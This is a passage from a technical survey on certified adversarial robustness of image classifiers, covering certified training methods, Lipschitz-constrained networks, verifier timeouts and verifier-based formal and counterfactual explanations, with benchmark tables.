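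The other reason is what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and each further layer combines more such fractions. If the first layer's weights all move along a straight line, the interval bound changes piecewise linearly, while the CROWN or Fast-Lin bound is a ratio of polynomials. In the worst case, the degree of these polynomials reaches 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

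The comparison in the table can't separate these causes, since the bounds differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues isolated the jumps better in another experiment. They widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a varying amount that never exceeded it but jumped as the weights changed. The varying version is therefore tighter. With a fixed amount of 1, training certified 80.0% of MNIST digits. The varying version certified 81.8% with few jumps but 57.0% with the most jumps, averaged over four runs. With an amount of 1.5, the fixed version still certified 77.3%, but the varying version with the most jumps certified only 11.3%, about what a network would score by calling every digit a 1.

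Repairing the bounds proved difficult, and none of the modified versions beat interval bounds. For example, always using the line of slope one removes CROWN's switch but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes permanently inactive.

Later work supports the diagnosis. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. With this smoothing, training with tight bounds produced good networks. The puzzle also depends on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned CROWN-IBP for CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The best settings at a radius of 2/255 kept much of the CROWN bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 dropped almost all of it.

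### How much progress is due to tuning

Certified training has many settings, most of which trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Published comparisons usually report one setting per method. *CTBENCH* (2024) made these comparisons fairer by retraining the methods in a common framework and searching systematically over their settings, but it still reported a single trade-off for each method.

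Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for all the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, meaning those where neither can rise without the other falling. They allowed 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. The table shows both accuracies for the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, under L∞ perturbations. Where the paper lists two settings, the table uses the one with higher certified accuracy.

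| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. At 8/255, all four methods certify about 35%, and the newer ones add only a few points of ordinary accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, all four certify 93% to 94%. A higher score there might not be an improvement, because small edits within that radius can change which digit people see.

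All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings, the test results were worse in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

### When the verifier runs out of time

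Kaulen also contributed six MTL-IBP networks to the 2026 verification competition. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results, again for L∞. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones to give the highest possible robust accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
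|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

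At 2/255, the standard network leads by almost six points if undecided images count as failures. But its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, and the wide network's from 60.28% to 74.61%. If the same share of undecided images is robust in both networks, the wide one is ahead only when that share exceeds 74%. So high a share seems unlikely among images that a strong verifier couldn't settle, so the standard network is probably more robust, but the proofs don't establish the ranking. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs.

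The undecided images take up most of the computing time. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 alone took about 400 hours. In their own study, Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the best CIFAR-10 trade-offs unchanged. They would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use longer time limits to certify a few more images.

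### Networks with a built-in certificate

Certified training for L2 often needs no search at all. It can use the property behind LipSim, with a general Lipschitz constant K in place of 1: moving the input by an L2 distance r moves the list of scores by at most K·r. The margin is the difference between two scores. When the list moves by a distance s, this difference changes by at most √2·s, which happens if one score rises by s/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. The label therefore stays the same within an L2 radius of

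R = margin / (√2 · K).

A margin of 0.5 with K = 1 certifies a radius of 0.354. One ordinary run of the network gives the margin, and K is the same for every image.

Finding a small valid K is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it may be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so any chain of them has constant 1, as each one does.

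This restriction makes it harder to fit the data, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) cites theoretical work showing that tight Lipschitz certificates need extra capacity. For years such networks were small. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and Wang, 2023) presented LiResNet, the first network to give fast, deterministic robustness guarantees on ImageNet.

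*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to models with one to two billion parameters. Earlier methods built each orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one at every training step, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly, using small rotations that a few matrix multiplications can approximate. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions in the image. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with its sign reversed.

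The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet under L2. BRONet is the largest network from 2025 in the comparison. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | L2 36/255 | L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not given |
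| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of the BRONet trained with generated images, despite having 23 times as many parameters. Its ordinary accuracy is almost five points higher. This radius is tiny, allowing an average change of less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale for a 224-by-224 colour image. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has more than twice LiResNet's ordinary accuracy, and its certified accuracy is eight points higher.

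Randomized smoothing still does better at that radius, where Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019. But a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and is computed along with the prediction, without classifying noisy copies of the input.

### What the proof costs

The two kinds of training can be compared across norms on CIFAR-10, because an L2 certificate at radius 108/255 also covers an L∞ radius of about 1.95/255, by the conversion used for randomized smoothing. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at that L2 radius and an ordinary accuracy, measured on unaltered images, of 92.7%. The standard CNN-7 trained with MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at L∞ radius 2/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. Training directly for L∞ thus gives about ten points more certified accuracy and about nine points less ordinary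 accuracy, though the networks differ greatly in size and training data.

Certified training loses much more accuracy at L∞ 8/255. The standard CNN-7 labels only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and better verifiers could raise its certified accuracy to at most 36.8%. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly and 73.7% under attack. Its true robust accuracy could be lower than the CNN-7's only if the attacks missed failures on more than a third of all test images. Certified training at this radius therefore probably produces less true robustness than adversarial training, as well as lower ordinary accuracy, though some of the gap must come from the leading model's size and extra training images.

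The certified networks still have one advantage, which is that no future attack within the stated radius can lower their certified accuracy. This matters most where a single failure would have very serious consequences and ordinary accuracy remains high enough for the job. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a classifier that mislabels more than two in five ordinary photographs is of little use, even if its certificates are sound.

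Better verifiers could reduce the need for special training. For L2, Chiu and colleagues report that adding branch and bound to their affine-image method raises its lead over earlier verifiers to between 27 and 63.5 points on five networks trained without Lipschitz constraints. Those networks have only a few thousand neurons each, so it is unclear how far better verifiers can replace certified training on larger ones.

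## Explanations computed by a verifier

A verifier checks whether a network keeps its answer while all of its inputs vary within a radius. If some inputs stay fixed and only the rest vary, the same check can show which inputs the answer depends on. A formal explanation of the answer at x is a set S of features, such as pixels, for which

label(f, x′) = label(f, x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

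The set of all features is always a valid explanation because fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary, so a useful explanation has to be small. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. A different minimal explanation may still be smaller, but finding the smallest one takes far more computation, so most systems compute only a minimal one. These sets are also called abductive explanations, or distance-restricted explanations when a radius limits the changes.

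### Freeing one feature at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute a minimal explanation as follows:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Pick a feature and let it vary within the radius, together with all the features freed so far.
3. Ask a verifier whether the label stays the same. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix the feature for good.
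4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass over the features is enough if the verifier is sound and complete. Freeing more features only enlarges the set of permitted inputs, so a feature that fails the check once would also fail it later.

The small network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how the explanation depends on the radius. The table gives the smallest margin around the input (0, 0).

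| Radius | Both features free | Only x₁ free | Only x₂ free | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no features |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | x₁ |
| 3 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | x₁ and x₂ |

These margins are exact, but a verifier may compute only a lower bound. At radius 1.5 with x₁ fixed at 0, the two weighted sums are x₂ and −x₂. Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to reach 1.5 at once, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the algorithm keeps both features. CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs add up to exactly 1.5 because the x₂ terms cancel, so the bound is 1 and the algorithm returns x₁ alone.

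A loose bound therefore makes the explanation longer but not false. The same happens with CROWN's bounds at radius 1, where no feature needs to be held fixed. They are tight enough to prove robustness when either feature varies alone but not when both vary together, so the explanation keeps whichever feature the algorithm tries last.

### VeriX on images

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to MNIST and to GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, using the verifier Marabou with a limit of five minutes per query. They tried the pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with the one whose change affects the network's confidence least.

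At an L∞ radius of 0.05, the average MNIST explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Trying the pixels in random order raised the average to 294 pixels, so a minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. On GTSRB, at a radius of 0.005, the average explanation contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds.

Replacing Marabou with a faster, incomplete verifier increased the size of the MNIST explanations from 181 to 331 pixels and reduced the time to 106 seconds. On GTSRB, the explanations grew only to 385 pixels and the time stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the radius, since simple bounds usually suffice when the permitted changes are tiny.

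The MNIST explanations include many dark background pixels because identifying a digit as a 2 with certainty also requires ruling out strokes that would make it a 0 or a 3. Many people would expect an explanation to mark only the strokes that are present, so a formal explanation can look odd even when it is correct.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a method that selects whole segments of an image and offers no formal guarantee. They kept each Anchors explanation and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations preserved the answer every time. The paper lists VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure covers only changes within the small radii above, so the comparison doesn't show how VeriX explanations would fare with a new background.

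### Faster methods and larger networks

VeriX needs one verifier query per pixel. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free half of the remaining pixels in one query and splits the group if the query fails. It also uses bounds to choose a better order for testing pixels. These changes made GTSRB explanations 38% smaller and cut the time on MNIST by 90%. The size of an explanation also helps detect wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data.

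In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) reuse work from one query in the next. Their program, FaVeX, keeps the cases from the previous branch-and-bound search. It also starts each attack from the result of the previous one and varies only the newly freed pixels. On a GTSRB network with 100 ReLUs, this reduced the average time from 477 seconds with binary search to 30 seconds.

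The table shows FaVeX's results on CIFAR-10, where each image has 1,024 pixels.

| Network | ReLUs | L∞ radius | Images | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 2/255 | 100 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| CNN-3 | 24,600 | 8/255 | 10 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7 | 230,000 | 16/255 | 3 | 733 | 109 minutes |

The rows differ in radius and training as well as size, so the growth isn't due to size alone. CNN-7 is the architecture used in much of the work on certified training. An explanation that covers 72% of the image gives little information about why the network gave its answer.

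De Palma and colleagues make such explanations more informative by separating pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from pixels on which it ran out of time. For CNN-7, 467 of the 733 pixels have a counterexample and 266 are undecided. The usual algorithm took about seven hours per image on the same task and found no counterexamples. FaVeX finds them by letting undecided pixels vary in later queries, which gives the attack more pixels to change.

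This change makes a counterexample weaker evidence that the tested pixel matters, because the counterexample may depend on the undecided pixels instead. In the paper's worked example with nine features, the usual algorithm proves that one feature can vary freely, but the new version lists it among those with a counterexample. The 467 pixels are therefore good candidates for closer inspection, but some may be unnecessary to the guarantee.

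### Freeing many pixels at once

Two pixels can each be harmless alone and change the answer together, so a program can't simply free every pixel that passes its own test. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this with a budget. CROWN gives a linear lower bound aᵀx′ + c on the margin. Varying pixel j by up to ε lowers this bound by at most ε|aⱼ|, so it is safe to free a set A of pixels if

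Σⱼ∈A ε|aⱼ| < aᵀx + c.

If there are several wrong classes, the condition must hold for each one. The program frees the pixels that use the least of the budget first, and continues until the budget runs out.

At radius 1.5, CROWN's bound for the small network is −0.5 − x₁. The budget at (0, 0) is negative, so the program can't free anything. FAME avoids this by first assuming that only a few features vary. If at most one of the two features varies, both weighted sums stay between −1.5 and 1.5, and the bound becomes 1 − x₁. The budget is now 1. Freeing x₂ uses none of it and freeing x₁ would use 1.5, so the program correctly frees x₂. On images, FAME repeats this process with tighter bounds after each round.

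The table compares average explanation sizes in pixels, with times in brackets, on images where the networks are not robust. The two fully connected networks have 20 hidden neurons each, and the convolutional ones have about 800 and 1,100.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
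| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but the third row is an exception. In the other rows, FAME alone produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ despite its looser bounds, because it chooses better pixels to free.

VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on a CIFAR-10 network with residual connections, at a radius of 2/255. On the same network, one round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476. The explanation still contains more than half the image, and without an exact verifier nobody can tell how many of those pixels are necessary.

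A formal explanation can be a region of feature values instead of a list of pixels. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes these regions with inequalities, such as x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 with x₃ fixed at 1. A region can show how far a feature may move, but one of the paper's methods slows down more than VeriX as networks get deeper.

### Counterfactual explanations

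A counterfactual explanation shows a similar input that gets a different answer. For a refused loan, it might be the same application with a slightly higher income. Wachter and colleagues defined the search in 2017 as minimising

r(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′),

where r is a distance, y′ is the desired answer, and λ sets the balance between staying close and changing the answer.

If r is a pixel norm, this is also a way to construct an adversarial example. A faint change spread over thousands of pixels is small under L2 or L∞, but ordinary networks react strongly to such changes. The nearest "dog" to a photograph of a cat is therefore usually the same cat with invisible noise, from which the reader learns nothing about how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. Wachter and colleagues called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name".

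On images with a pixel norm, a better search for counterfactuals doesn't avoid adversarial examples. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses exact solvers to find the nearest counterfactual with a guarantee. The distance to it is the maximum safe radius, so in this setting the solver would return the closest adversarial example.

Zaher and colleagues replace the pixel norm with the length of a path through the features of an adversarially trained network. Their method works as follows:

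1. Translate the original image and some image of the target class into codes for an image generator, and place a series of codes between them.
2. Adjust the intermediate codes so that the robust features change as little as possible along the path. If xᵢ is the i-th generated image, hₖ gives the features at layer k, wₖ corrects for layer size and δt is the step length, the quantity to minimise is E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) · ‖hₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖₂².
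3. Release the end of the path and add the classifier's loss for the target class, with a weight that grows over time.
4. At intervals, cut the path at the image nearest the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and continue from there.

Starting from a real image of the target class helps avoid adversarial examples, where a search that moves outwards from the original tends to stop. The table shows results on photographs of animal faces. REVISE penalises pixel distance, VSGD uses no distance, and RSGD and RSGD-C account for the generator's geometry but measure it with pixels or ordinary classifier features.

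| Method | L2 | Distance in robust features | LPIPS | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Path in robust features | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 95% |

REVISE is the best method by L2 and nearly the worst by robust features, so the ranking depends on the choice of distance. Zaher and colleagues measured the robust distance with a different network from the one that guided the search. This makes the comparison fairer, but both networks are adversarially trained, so it still favours a method built on such features. That method also leads under LPIPS, which is more independent evidence because LPIPS uses an ordinary network.

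The method doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, and it can only show images that the generator can produce. Its counterfactuals are closer by several network-based measures, and the published examples look sensible. But the study collected no new data from people, and a test with human viewers would be needed to establish that the counterfactuals explain the classifier better. The lack of such a test matters for a dispute with Browne and Swift, who argued in 2020 that no distance can separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because only what a change means to people can do so.

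### When a heat map changes and the answer doesn't

A heat map colours each pixel by its contribution to the answer. One simple version scores each feature by the gradient of the margin, which measures the effect of a tiny change in that feature. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warned that small changes to the input can alter these scores, and the small network shows how.

| Input | Margin | Gradient | Features highlighted |
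|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 2.48 | (−2, 0) | x₁ only |
| (0, 0.01) | 2.49 | (−1, −1) | both equally |
| (−0.01, 0) | 2.50 | (0, 0) | neither |

The inputs are almost identical and the answer is clear for each, but the maps are completely different. Each map is correct, because the network's gradient does change between these inputs. A more stable map would have to describe a larger neighbourhood than the gradient does.

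Formal explanations do this, and at radius 1.5 all three inputs have the same explanation, x₁. Explanations can still change abruptly between nearby inputs when the radius is close to the maximum safe radius. At a radius of 1.245, the input (0, 0) needs no fixed features, but (0.01, 0) needs x₁ fixed.

Measuring the stability of heat maps on images requires a distance between maps, and distances such as L2 can again fail to match human perception. If a map marks an outline one pixel wide and the outline moves sideways by a pixel, the L2 distance is large and the highlighted pixels may no longer overlap, though a reader would see the same outline. Conversely, if a small highlighted spot moves from a tumour to the healthy tissue beside it, few pixels change but the map's meaning reverses.

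LPIPS or DreamSim might handle the moving outline better, but both were developed using people's judgments of photographs and synthetic pictures, not heat maps. Their agreement with people on photographs is therefore weak evidence that they suit heat maps. A direct test would be to show people pairs of maps and ask whether the maps look different and whether they suggest different reasons for the model's answer. The tumour example suggests that the best distance could depend on which question is asked.

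### Does local robustness help explanation?

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) argues that robustness tools can't establish that a model is robust but are valuable for computing explanations. Its objection starts from the fact that no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. In one example, a classifier with a single input switches labels at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is robust up to a radius of 0.0054, but the switching point is not robust at any radius.

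They conclude that proofs on sampled test images, as in the verification competition, are inconclusive. To support this, they used Marabou to search for any two nearby inputs with different labels. It found such pairs for three fully connected networks in under a minute, even at a radius of 0.001, but reached its one-hour limit on two convolutional networks.

This is a sound objection to inferring from a few proofs that a model is robust everywhere. It doesn't undermine a proof about one photograph, or a certified accuracy, which covers only a share of the test images. Izza and Marques-Silva also criticise the definition of certified robustness used by Cohen and colleagues, but they read it more strictly than its wording requires. The definition requires a guarantee within "some set" around each input, which could shrink near a boundary, while their reading requires the same radius everywhere.

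The objection does not apply to explanations, because each one concerns a single input. Izza and Marques-Silva use the same kind of query to compute contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the answer if they vary while the rest stay fixed. In the small network at radius 3, x₁ and x₂ can each change the answer alone, so each is a contrastive explanation. A formal explanation must fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, so here it must fix both.

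Their contrastive explanations for images averaged 218 pixels in 77 seconds on GTSRB and 360 pixels in 188 seconds on MNIST. They call these succinct, although 360 pixels is 46% of an MNIST image. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) investigates how to find the smallest contrastive explanations and how to score each feature by listing many explanations.

Robustness also limits formal explanations. If the network is locally robust at the chosen radius, no feature needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty. For one MNIST digit in the VeriX paper, this happened at a radius of 0.01. The radius must therefore exceed the maximum safe radius, which is larger for more robust networks. De Palma and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST for a network trained at 0.2, and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 for one trained at 2/255.

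At such radii, some permitted images may show a different object, as Tramèr and colleagues found for MNIST digits at 0.3. That would be a flaw in a robustness test but can help an explanation. For one MNIST digit, De Palma and colleagues found that the pixels with counterexamples pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. The permitted images also include meaningless noise, so other pixels may enter an explanation because of changes no person would notice.
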